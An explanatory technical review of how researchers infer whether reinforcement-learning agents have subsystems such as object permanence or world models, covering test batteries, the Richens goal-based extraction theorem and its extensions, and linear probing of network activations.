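*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used three families of tasks from that battery. In the cup tasks, a reward falls behind one of three walls, and the agent must choose the correct ramp to reach it. In the hole tasks, the reward falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes. In the rolling tasks, it rolls to one side of the arena, sometimes while the lights are out, and ends up behind a wall. Each family has control versions with a similar layout in which the reward stays visible.

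The study compared 30 children aged 4 to 7 with five PPO agents and five Dreamer-v3 agents, which learn to predict future states. It also included random agents and a hand-coded agent that approached visible rewards and avoided obstacles but had no memory. The software agents faced 4,202 tasks, and the children faced 51 of them. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed, first with the reward visible and then with it hidden.

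| Agent | Cups, visible → hidden | Holes, visible → hidden | Rolling, visible → hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 13 → 7 | 9 → 3 | 7 → 3 |
| Hand-coded agent without memory | 42 → 11 | 58 → 4 | 68 → 49 |
| Dreamer 3, trained on every visible task | 1 → 0 | 70 → 6 | 41 → 21 |
| Dreamer 4, trained on samples of visible and hidden tasks | 6 → 7 | 21 → 6 | 27 → 25 |
| Children | 47 → 61 | 71 → 69 | 71 → 68 |

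No PPO agent passed more than 5% of the hidden tasks in any family. Voudouris and colleagues concluded that only the children showed robust object permanence.

The hole tasks give the clearest evidence. Dreamer 3 reached a reward in a shallow hole about as often as the children did, but it almost always failed when the hole was deep enough to hide the reward. It had trained on the visible versions but not the hidden ones, so the unfamiliar scenes may explain some of this gap. Dreamer 4 had trained on a sample of both and still did much worse when the reward was hidden.

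The trained agents' cup results are much less informative because the agents could rarely reach the reward even when it was in plain view. Training lasted only 2 to 10 million steps, and some agents seem to have lost basic skills as they trained on harder tasks. Dreamer 1, trained only on basic tasks, passed 80% of them, but Dreamer 3 passed 18%. Longer or better-organised training might change these results considerably.

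### Two ways to draw the wrong conclusion

An agent can have a subsystem and fail the test for another reason, or lack it and pass by using a shortcut. If the only alternative to having subsystem S is one particular shortcut, a pass changes the odds that the agent has S as follows:

odds(S | pass) = odds(S) × P(pass | S) / P(pass | shortcut)

The Animal-AI results can illustrate this if the children stand in for agents with object permanence and the hand-coded agent for those without it. Passing a hidden hole task then multiplies the odds that an agent has object permanence by 69.18/3.85, or about 18, while passing a hidden rolling task multiplies them by only 68.18/48.57, or about 1.4. These figures are rough because the children played fewer tasks and differ from the hand-coded agent in many other ways.

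Which family of tasks exposes a shortcut depends on the shortcut. An agent that goes to the place where it last saw the reward can pass the cup and hole tasks without expecting the reward to still exist there, but it fails the rolling tasks when the reward changes course in the dark. An agent that always looks behind the largest wall would pass many rolling tasks, but would fail the cup tasks, where the walls are the same size, and the hole tasks, which have no walls. Testing an agent on all three families is therefore better than testing it on many more tasks from one.

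Control tasks guard against the opposite mistake of concluding that an agent lacks a subsystem it has. An agent that fails to reach visible rewards would also fail tasks with hidden rewards, whether or not it had object permanence, so failing the hidden tasks is little evidence that it lacks this ability. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) uses dogs to illustrate the same danger in animal research, because later studies with several independent measures suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

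### Varying difficulty and appearance separately

A battery of tests can reduce both errors if it varies the demands on the subsystem independently of everything else. To test object permanence, the experimenter can increase the number of hiding places or how long the reward stays hidden, and separately change the colour of the walls or the distance to the reward. An agent that fails more often as the hiding time grows, whatever the wall colour, probably has trouble keeping track of the object. If it instead fails whenever the walls are green, even when the reward is hidden only briefly, the problem is how it responds to the wall colour.

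Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, developed a statistical way to combine such results. For simple tasks that require reaching a visible reward, their model is roughly

P(success) = (1 − ε) × σ(N − d) × σ(V − s) + ε × ν

N is the agent's navigation ability, V is its visual ability, d is the distance to the reward, and s measures how small the reward is. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, ε is the level of unexplained noise, and ν is a constant. The full model also includes a preference for left or right and an extra cost for rewards behind the agent. Because the model multiplies the two abilities, good navigation cannot make up for an inability to see the reward. If the reward is large enough to see easily and there is no noise, the agent succeeds about 88% of the time when d is two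 units below N, 50% when d equals N, and 12% when d is two units above N.

Fitting the model to one agent's successes and failures gives estimates of that agent's abilities, with a measure of uncertainty. Burden and colleagues fitted the model separately to 68 entrants in an Animal-AI competition, using 69 tasks. For agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, the model predicted results on unseen tasks better than the agent's average score did.

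To check the method against known answers, one team invented 30 simulated agents and generated their results on an object-permanence battery of 2,188 tasks. The other team inferred each agent's abilities from the results, using a larger model that included memory, ramps and lava. This second team described the agent correctly in about 75% of cases. It was good at recognising agents that had object permanence but failed for another reason, such as poor vision or trouble with lava.

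One agent usually failed when the object hiding the reward was bright green. The second team's model left out colour, so the team mistakenly inferred that the agent had a slight weakness with lava. Another agent had reliable object permanence only in the cup tasks. The model also left out the type of task, so the agent's failures in other tasks counted as evidence that it lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. Varying a feature in the tasks therefore helps only if the analysis includes that feature.

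The second team also missed both agents that went to where they had last seen the reward. These agents passed 99% and 94% of the tasks. Their strategy fails in the rolling tasks, but only 36 of the rolling tasks in the battery had a hidden reward. Burden and colleagues suggest giving such tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else. The battery was designed to avoid the problem of rare situations described in the previous section, but the problem occurred here too.

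More recent work has applied these designs to models that generate video. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a 300-question exam on object permanence and solidity, and reports human ratings of 14 such models. The exam tests only a model's predictions, so it cannot show whether an agent built on the model would search for a hidden object.

*CheeseBench* (2026) adapts experiments on rodents, mainly to test language models, but also tests a simple reinforcement learner that stores a value for each situation and action. This learner passed 98% of trials in a conditioning task and 100% in another, ShuttleBox, but none in the mazes. Its average of 31.2% was below the 38.0% of an agent acting at random, so the average alone doesn't show that it learned two tasks almost perfectly.

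One of the mazes has several arms, and the subject must remember for more than 20 steps which ones it has already visited. Rodents succeed about 70% of the time. Six open-weight language models received the maze as a text diagram, and the best succeeded 10% of the time. Poor memory is a plausible explanation, but a model that misread the diagram would also fail. Marking the visited arms on the diagram would remove the need to remember them and leave the rest of the task almost unchanged, so any improvement would show how much of the failure came from forgetting.

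## Inferring a world model from success on many goals

Object-permanence batteries and similar tests check for one subsystem in situations that an experimenter designed. Researchers can also check for a world model using a theorem by Richens and colleagues, whose proof gives a procedure for extracting the model from the policy of an agent that succeeds at enough different goals. They contrast the result with Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent can keep consulting its surroundings instead of representing them internally. The later success of agents without an explicit world model seemed to support him.

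### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent observes the state completely. The transition probabilities stay fixed over time. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. This excludes environments with irreversible accidents, such as one where a delivery robot can fall down a staircase and be unable to get back up.

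The agent receives a goal as well as its observations. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence, such as collecting a parcel, then reaching the fourth floor, then putting the parcel down. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, so this one has depth 3. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as delivering the parcel or leaving it with a receptionist. Its depth is then the number of sub-goals in the longest alternative.

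A failure rate δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal g of depth at most n, the agent must satisfy

P(agent achieves g) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest probability that any policy achieves g)

If the best policy delivers the parcel 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must deliver it at least 72% of the time. The original theorem also requires a deterministic agent, which always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

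Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and let P̂ be the estimate extracted from the agent's policy. For n greater than 1, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for every combination of s, a and s′.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose the delivery robot drives forward onto its charger and the contacts connect with probability P. A tester wants to find out what the robot's policy implies about P. The tester gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

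- turn left now, then make ten docking attempts of which at most k succeed
- turn right now, then make ten docking attempts of which more than k succeed

The two options are incompatible, and the robot's first turn commits it to one. After that, the robot only has to keep returning to the charger and driving forward. It can't influence how many attempts succeed, so the tester needs to observe only the first turn.

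The number of successes follows a binomial distribution. If P = 0.7, the options have these chances:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The tester repeats the question with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and records k\*, the first value at which the robot turns left. An optimal robot switches at 7, so the tester estimates P as 7/10. Any P between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch, and more docking attempts would narrow this range.

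An imperfect robot may choose the worse option, but only if that option's chance is at least 1 − δ times the better one's. With δ = 0.1, the robot must still switch at 7, because no pair in the table is that close. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

The error bound follows from the same reasoning. Let X be the number of successes in N attempts. The robot turned left at k\* and right at k\* − 1, which implies

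P(X ≤ k\*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k\*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

So k\* can't lie far out in either tail of the distribution. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality states that X exceeds its mean by t standard deviations or more with probability at most 1/(1 + t²), and likewise below the mean. Combining it with the two conditions gives t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ), and therefore

|k\* − NP| ≤ √( NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ) )

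Dividing by N gives the error of the estimate k\*/N. Each attempt has two sub-goals, one for driving forward at the charger and one for the outcome, and the first turn adds one more. The depth is therefore n = 2N + 1, and substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives the bound in the theorem.

Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model. The theorem assumes the agent is competent at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only its competence at these either-or goals.

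### Common events and rare ones

Goals of depth 101 allow 50 attempts. If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075, so the estimate must lie between about 0.425 and 0.575. If P = 0.01 and δ = 0, the error is at most about 0.014. This bound is smaller, but it is larger than the probability itself, so the estimate could be zero even though the agent is perfect.

In this case the estimate is zero. The chance of no successes in 50 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so "at most k" is the better option for every k, including 0. An agent that treated the event as impossible would make the same choices. The estimate is also zero for any other P below about 0.0138.

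Longer goals can reveal rarer events. For the bound to fall below P itself, n must satisfy

n − 1 > 2(1 − P) / (P(1 − δ))

With P = 0.01 and a perfect agent, this requires a depth of about 200. If someone steps in front of the robot on one in 10,000 trips down a corridor, the required depth is about 20,000. A robot that is competent at shorter goals may therefore not have learned that people step out, so rare hazards need separate tests.

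### Goals that take only one step

A myopic agent, which pursues only goals that its next action can achieve, needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work, so the transition probabilities cannot be inferred from its policy. Richens and colleagues prove this using environments in which every action has the same effects. Every action is then optimal, whatever the chance of reaching the target, so any policy is compatible with any value of P.

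The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby has a related weakness. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret the policy's assignment of actions to states as a model of the environment, but the policy could assign the same action to every state. For example, a robot that keeps a lift door open by always holding down the button would count as having a model of the lift.

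Nayebi (2026) connects the two cases in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. A constant policy can be enough for immediate control, but it fails once a goal requires several coordinated steps. The goals in the docking example require such steps because the right first turn depends on what will happen over many later attempts.

### Extracting models from imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most 5 states. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with 10 agents for each length. They then gave the agents either-or goals with depth settings from 10 to 600 and extracted a world model from the agents' choices.

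These agents violated the theorem's main assumption. Whatever their training and the depth of the goals, they failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the bound guaranteed nothing. The extracted models were still fairly accurate on average:

| Steps of training | Mean error, depth 10 | Mean error, depth 100 | Mean error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
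| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

For comparison, the possible outcomes of an action had an average probability of at least 0.2. Deeper goals reduced the error up to a depth of about 100 and made little difference after that. The remaining error probably came from inaccuracies in what the agents themselves had learned, since longer training reduced it much further.

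However, each agent already contained an explicit transition model and planned with it. The extraction procedure used only the agent's choices, so the experiment is good evidence that choices can reveal a model. It doesn't test whether a network trained on reward alone would develop one.

The theorem covers such a network if it is competent enough, but it shows only that the policy encodes the transition probabilities, which can be read from its choices instead of its activations. It leaves open whether the agent uses a model to plan, because a giant table listing the correct first turn for every goal would yield the same estimates without planning. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this, but warn that testing for a world model by intervening on a network's internal state risks circular reasoning.

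The procedure may also miss part of an agent's world model. An agent that has an accurate model but plans badly can make poor choices that don't reflect the model's accuracy, and a probe of its activations might recover more of the model.

### Agents that randomise or see only part of the environment

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomise their actions and to agents that can't observe the full state.

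For agents that randomise, the tester looks for the value of k at which the agent begins to favour "at most k" more than half the time. The failure rate must be below 1/2. The chances of the two options add up to 1, so an agent that flips a coin succeeds half the time, while the best policy can't succeed more than all of the time. A coin-flipper therefore meets the requirement for δ = 1/2 on all these goals without knowing anything about P. Below that limit, the error for N attempts is at most

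√( 2P(1 − P)L/N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) )

With 50 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.121, compared with 0.075 for a deterministic agent.

The same bound holds under partial observation, even if every state looks identical to the agent, but the goals still refer to the true states and there is no time limit. A robot without sensors could commit to "more than k successes" and then wander at random until it had made all its docking attempts. It would need to know the probability of docking, but it wouldn't need to recognise the charger or notice that it had achieved the goal. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, even an optimal agent could know nothing about the transition probabilities.

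Cifuentes also simplifies the questions. The original goals allow successes and failures in any order, so each goal combines an enormous number of sequences. For deterministic agents, it is enough to offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If P = 0.2, an optimal robot would choose seven failures in a row (probability 0.21) over a single success, but would choose the success over eight failures (0.17). These choices put P between about 0.188 and 0.203. The error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

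Nayebi handles partial observation differently, using bets about what the agent will observe. These bets can measure how much worse the delivery robot does if it doesn't remember how it has used its battery. Suppose the robot has to bet on whether its battery will last another hour. The correct answer is yes with probability 0.9 if the robot left the charger ten minutes ago, and 0.1 if it left three hours ago. If its memory is the same in both situations, it is right 50% of the time on average across the two, however it bets, while the best policy is right 90% of the time.

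Yes-or-no bets reveal only whether the agent treats an outcome as more or less likely than not. To find the probability the agent assigns, the tester has to repeatedly offer it a choice between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with known odds, changing the lottery's odds each time.

### Adapting to a changed environment

We can also infer a world model from an agent's success when its environment changes, rather than its goals. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model. A causal model consists of a diagram of which variables influence which others, together with the probabilities involved.

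For example, a program might predict whether a corridor is occupied from whether its lights are on. People switch on the lights when they enter, but ordinary records would look the same if the lights attracted people. Suppose the building manager forces the lights to stay on. If occupants normally switch them on, the lights no longer indicate whether anyone is there, and the program should predict from how often the corridor is occupied. If the lights attract people, it should keep predicting that someone is there. The predictions of a program that knows about the change and adapts correctly therefore show whether people cause the lights to be on or the lights cause people to come.

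In the proof, an algorithm applies such changes in varying proportions and finds the points where the agent's best decision switches. These points play the same role as k\* in the docking example. For an optimal agent, they determine the full causal model of everything that affects its success, except in a few finely tuned environments. For a slightly suboptimal agent, errors in the model grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall, and the diagram may omit weak influences.

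The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions and classifications. It applies to the program that watches the corridor, but not to a robot whose driving changes where people walk.

Within these limits, adapting to changes in the environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. In a fixed environment, an agent can plan perfectly if it knows how likely each combination of lights and people is at the next step, even if it doesn't know which causes which. Nayebi adds that even an agent that knows these transition probabilities perfectly generally can't answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a parcel that arrived late would have been on time if the robot had taken the other corridor on that trip.

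### Whether an agent meets the premise

A policy trained end to end on a single reward usually doesn't take goals as input. We can't give the ordinary delivery robot a choice between docking at most six times and docking more than six times, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, however well it delivers parcels.

Lu, Wu and colleagues argue in *World Models in Pieces* (2026) that a uniform failure rate is unrealistic even for agents that do accept goals. They prove that for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect deterministic agent that considers only the current state and goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Compounding errors make this plausible for other agents too. An agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of 100 independent sub-goals would complete the whole sequence only 37% as often as the best policy.

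This result is consistent with the theorem, which sets a maximum depth and allows agents to remember their history. But it weakens one of the theorem's implications, that even an unreliable agent must have a very accurate model if its goals are long enough. Under the bound, an agent with δ = 0.9 at depth 10,001 would encode a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.022. It is unclear whether a realistic agent could maintain even that failure rate across all goals of such depth.

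One response is to assume a low failure rate only on average, as Nayebi does. This assumption is easier to satisfy, but an agent can have a low average failure rate while neglecting a subsystem. Suppose an agent's average failure rate is 1%, and a confident prediction in its tests is one made with at least 90% certainty. If half of the tests concern people, Nayebi's result implies that the agent's memory fails to distinguish situations requiring opposite confident predictions in at most 4.5% of the cases about people. If only 1% of the tests concern people, the calculated limit is 225%, so the result guarantees nothing about those cases. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes situations that its goals never test.

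Checking the premise is also harder than extracting the model. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With about 50 values of k for each, the tester needs to ask roughly 100,000 questions, and a deterministic agent responds to each with a single action. To confirm the agent's failure rate, the tester must compare its success with that of the best possible policy, which depends on the probabilities the tester is trying to recover. The number of questions also grows quickly with the size of the environment, since 30 yes-or-no features produce more than a billion states.

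The extracted model can't confirm that the agent was competent. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, it is possible to construct an incorrect world model in which the same behaviour would count as competent. They therefore certify individual transitions against an outside reference. The tester asks the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1, for each r, and works out which values of P fit its choices. If the true P, taken from a simulator or from reliable data, lies in that range, the tester certifies the transition. The error is then at most

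1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

for δ below 1/2. The first term shrinks faster than the original bound as n grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it stays at about 0.031 however deep the goals are.

Lu and colleagues tried this in a maze with 625 states, using agents that planned with models learned from limited experience. The agent consistently found near-optimal routes when they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, but it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. Some difference was to be expected, because the certification had already used the true probabilities to find where the agent's model was accurate. The method therefore best suits a tester who knows how part of the environment works and wants to check whether the agent has learned it. A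 failed check is harder to interpret, since either a wrong model or bad planning could have caused it.

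## Reading a subsystem out of the network's activations

The docking questions work only with an agent that accepts goals, and the ordinary delivery robot doesn't. However, an engineer with a copy of its network can record the activations as the robot drives and check whether they contain the information a subsystem would need. The standard tool for this is a linear probe.

### Fitting a linear probe

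Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the robot keeps track of its charge. The engineer first chooses the quantity, here the charge c in percent, and a way to measure it, such as an accurate meter whose reading never reaches the policy. The engineer then runs the robot for many episodes with the policy's weights frozen, and records the true charge and the activations h of one layer, perhaps 512 numbers, at every time step.

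Next, the engineer fits a linear formula to these records:

ĉ = w·h + b

The formula multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. The fitting procedure picks the w and b that minimise

(1/N) Σₙ (cₙ − w·hₙ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the average squared error over N time steps. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

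The last step is to score the probe on episodes that played no part in the fitting. Holding out whole episodes matters because neighbouring time steps are nearly identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the test cases into the training data. The usual score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average charge. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. If the charge has a standard deviation of 20 points, an r² of 0.75 corresponds to a typical error of 10 points.

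For a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether a person is in the robot's path, the probe passes w·h + b through the sigmoid function σ to get a probability. The engineer should use equal numbers of yes and no cases, because if someone is in the path in only 1% of cases, a probe that always outputs "no" is 99% accurate.

### Controls that make a score meaningful

The battery's voltage reading is one of the network's inputs, and it may already predict the charge fairly well. The engineer can test this with a probe on the raw input. If that probe scores as high as the one on the activations, the engineer can't conclude that the network computed anything. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) points out that a network can't hold more information about its input than the input does. It can only put that information into a form that a simple probe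 can extract.

A second control is to probe an untrained network of the same design on the same episodes. Even random weights mix the inputs in many ways, and a network with memory keeps traces of earlier inputs before any training. If the probe scores high on the untrained network, we can't conclude that training created the information.

The probe might also have learned the task by itself. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. They defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

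| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score equally well on the real tags, but the large one scores almost as well on nonsense tags, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

Later work disputes how to build this control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed tag rewards pure memorisation, whereas a real English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. If the activations clearly identify each word, any fixed list of tags is fairly easy to read from them.

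Location could confound a probe of the delivery robot, as word identity does in ELMo. If people are usually in the lobby, a probe for people might score well by reading only the robot's location. The engineer can test for this by shuffling the true labels among moments recorded at the same place and fitting a second probe to the shuffled labels. The second probe can learn only how often people appear at each place, so how far the first probe outscores it measures what the activations reveal beyond location. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of shuffle for positions in a language model's chain of reasoning, and all 50 of its main probes beat the shuffled version.

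### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games, so nothing in its training rewarded it for using human concepts. McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of many human concepts in each position. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation function has named parts. The researchers wrote another 116, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

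They fitted a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many stages of training. A layer has 16,384 activations, so they used a penalty that pushes most of each probe's weights to zero. For controls, they probed the raw board and tried to predict random numbers.

Probes for Stockfish's overall score did badly early in training and improved substantially only after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, their r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers. The probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate became more accurate from layer to layer, which suggests that the network works out some of the opponent's possible moves before the program's separate search procedure begins. A second training run gave similar results. By contrast, a probe could read the number of either player's pieces from the board itself, so its success is not evidence of what the network learned.

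McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for a half-finished exchange, because its search will follow the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway, so it is more useful for its network to anticipate the capture.

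### Maps and collisions in blind agents

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* used a linear probe to test whether agents had learned to detect collisions. The agents had no collision sensor, so they had to infer a collision from an unexpectedly short movement. The probe detected collisions from the agents' memory with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and still reached 96% with only 10 of the 3,072 memory units. Finding the agents' position in memory would prove little, because they received their position and heading as input.

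To look for maps, the experimenters trained a separate network, a decoder, to draw the free floor space within 2.5 metres of an agent's path from the agent's final memory. The overlap between the predicted and true free space, as a share of the area that either covered, averaged 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for an untrained network moved along the same paths. This difference must come from the memories, because in both cases the decoder could use what it had learned about houses in general, for example by drawing a second wall parallel to the first.

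In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, the experimenters also used a second agent as a kind of probe. They trained it to make the same trips as the first agent, starting each one with the first agent's final memory. Path efficiency, which counts failed trips as zero, was 62.9% for the first agent and 85.0% for the second. Starting the second agent with an empty memory, or one from an untrained network, lowered its score by about 13 points. The first agent's memory therefore held information that an agent could use to find shortcuts, although the first agent may not have used all of it.

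### What a real robot's memory contained

The blind agents navigated simulated houses, whereas *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) studied a physical robot over 262 navigation episodes. The robot's policy learned in simulation from camera images, depth readings, estimates of its own position and the coordinates of a goal. About three times a second, it chose one of 28 combinations of forward and turning speed. On the real robot it reached 92.5% of its goals, compared with 10% for a policy trained in a simulator that ignored the robot's momentum and response time.

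Janny and colleagues tested whether the policy's memory contained information about the robot's motion by fitting linear probes to predict the robot's future position from its current memory. In simulated scenes that were new to the policy, the average error was 0.767 metres about 6 seconds ahead, when the robot could have travelled up to 6 metres at the maximum training speed of 1 metre per second. The error fell to 0.441 metres when the probe also received the goal and the command issued just before the moment being predicted. That command comes later than the memory, so the lower error partly reflects information the experimenters supplied. It would be useful to compare both errors with the error from assuming that the robot keeps its current velocity, which is one of the policy's inputs.

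Altering the simulated robot's response time or damping reduced the policy's success almost as much as comparable errors in the robot's measured position. This behavioural evidence fits the view that the policy had learned how the robot moves and relied on that knowledge.

The researchers also trained a network to map the 3-by-3-metre area around the robot from the robot's memory. On recordings from 14 real episodes, the maps matched the building well, even near doors and glass walls, but had large errors in the depth sensors' blind spot. The robot can see much of an area this small at any moment, so a probe trained on the current depth readings would help show how much of the map came from memory.

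They found no evidence of correct long-term plans when they compared the robot's choices in 60 real episodes with those of a conventional route planner that had the floor plan. The robot often agreed with the planner near doorways. On one route, where the goal was close in a straight line but far by corridor, the robot failed all three times.

The policy had an extra output trained to predict the goal's position relative to the robot, using true positions from the simulator. This training, as well as reward, encouraged the policy's memory to track position, which complicates the claim that all this came from end-to-end training.

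### Foraging agents that someone taught to track position

Sometimes a subsystem can be found only in networks that have such an extra output. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to survive in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. An agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It must find cows and water, sleep and avoid predators, and its reward depends on keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. After the agent eats the cows in one place, they run out there for a while, so it helps to remember other places.

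Simmons-Edler and colleagues first studied the agents' behaviour. In a new landscape, agents explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict which feeding place an agent would choose, based on what had happened at each place before. Agents preferred places they had visited recently and where they had eaten less often, seen more cows and met fewer predators. Closeness to water made no difference. Agents without a memory did much worse at the task.

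The researchers then fitted linear probes to the agents' 512 memory units, using the first 75% of each episode, and tested them on the rest. The probes predicted the agent's displacement better than a baseline based on average movement, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. The same probes also worked across different landscapes, though these all had the same size and orientation.

The forecasts suggest planning, but a simpler explanation is that these agents periodically returned to their starting point. Knowing that an agent is far to the north is then enough to guess that it will soon head south. A probe given only the agent's current position would show how much of the forecast requires a plan.

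Like the robot, these agents had an extra output that learned to predict their position relative to the start. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed it, the probes did no better than chance, and performance fell in large landscapes but not in small ones. Reward alone apparently did not teach the agents to track their position, even where doing so would have helped. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the problem in large landscapes was not evident from the reward curves, and they attribute it to the agents' inability to predict their own position.

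### Readable information may be unused or misidentified

None of these probes shows that a policy acts on the information. In the foraging study, removing most of the network's connections during training made position moderately easier to decode but barely changed performance or behaviour. Janny and colleagues came closer to testing whether the policy uses the information. When they periodically erased the robot's memory, its success rate fell, but this removed everything in the memory, not just the information they had probed for.

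A probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the intended quantity. McGrath and colleagues note that held-out data can't rule this out, because the correlation will usually hold there too.

VPT, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, shows how such a coincidence could mislead. It first learned from 70,000 hours of human play, then learned through reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe, a task that starts with chopping down a tree. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined VPT's attention weights, which measure how much the network draws on each frame in its 6.4-second memory. Most weight went to the last few frames and some key moments, such as when a block had just broken. These moments may help VPT recognise which stage of the task it has reached, but Jucys and colleagues call this speculative.

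The attention weights did not show what VPT treated as a tree. Because vision models often rely on misleading cues, Jucys and colleagues tested VPT by placing a villager in brown clothes under some leaves, with invisible blocks to keep him from walking away. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, apparently mistaking him for a tree trunk.

A probe for tree trunks might have scored almost perfectly on VPT's ordinary play even if the network represented only "something brown under leaves", because a brown shape under leaves is nearly always a trunk in that data. The engineer can reduce the risk of being misled by such a score by adding staged scenes to the held-out data. For example, the engineer should also test a probe for people near the delivery robot on scenes with coat stands and padded dummies.

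### When a probe finds nothing

Suppose the delivery robot needs to detect whether a person is moving towards its path. Let s be +1 if the person is on the right and −1 if on the left, and let v be +1 if they are walking right and −1 if walking left. The person is approaching when s and v have opposite signs, so the probe's target is −s × v. If the network stores s and v in separate units, and all four combinations are equally common, the best linear probe has an r² of 0, even though the network holds all the information needed to tell whether the person is approaching.

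A probe with a hidden layer would find the answer, but it could do so by combining s and v itself, so its success would not be evidence that the network ever combines them. Flexible probes can therefore perform part of the computation they are meant to detect, though simple probes can miss a subsystem that the network has.

Researchers can also probe for the wrong quantity or in the wrong place. In ForageWorld, probes could decode position relative to the starting point, but did no better than chance on position relative to the agent's own body. Researchers who had tested only the second would have concluded that the agents didn't track their position. In AlphaZero, the probe for threats worked best in the early layers and much worse in later ones, so probing only the last layer would have largely missed the threat information. McGrath and colleagues also warn that their penalty on weights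 could make the probe miss information spread across the board. If the network encodes a capturable queen at the queen's current square, a probe with few weights may cover only the squares where queens are most often in danger.

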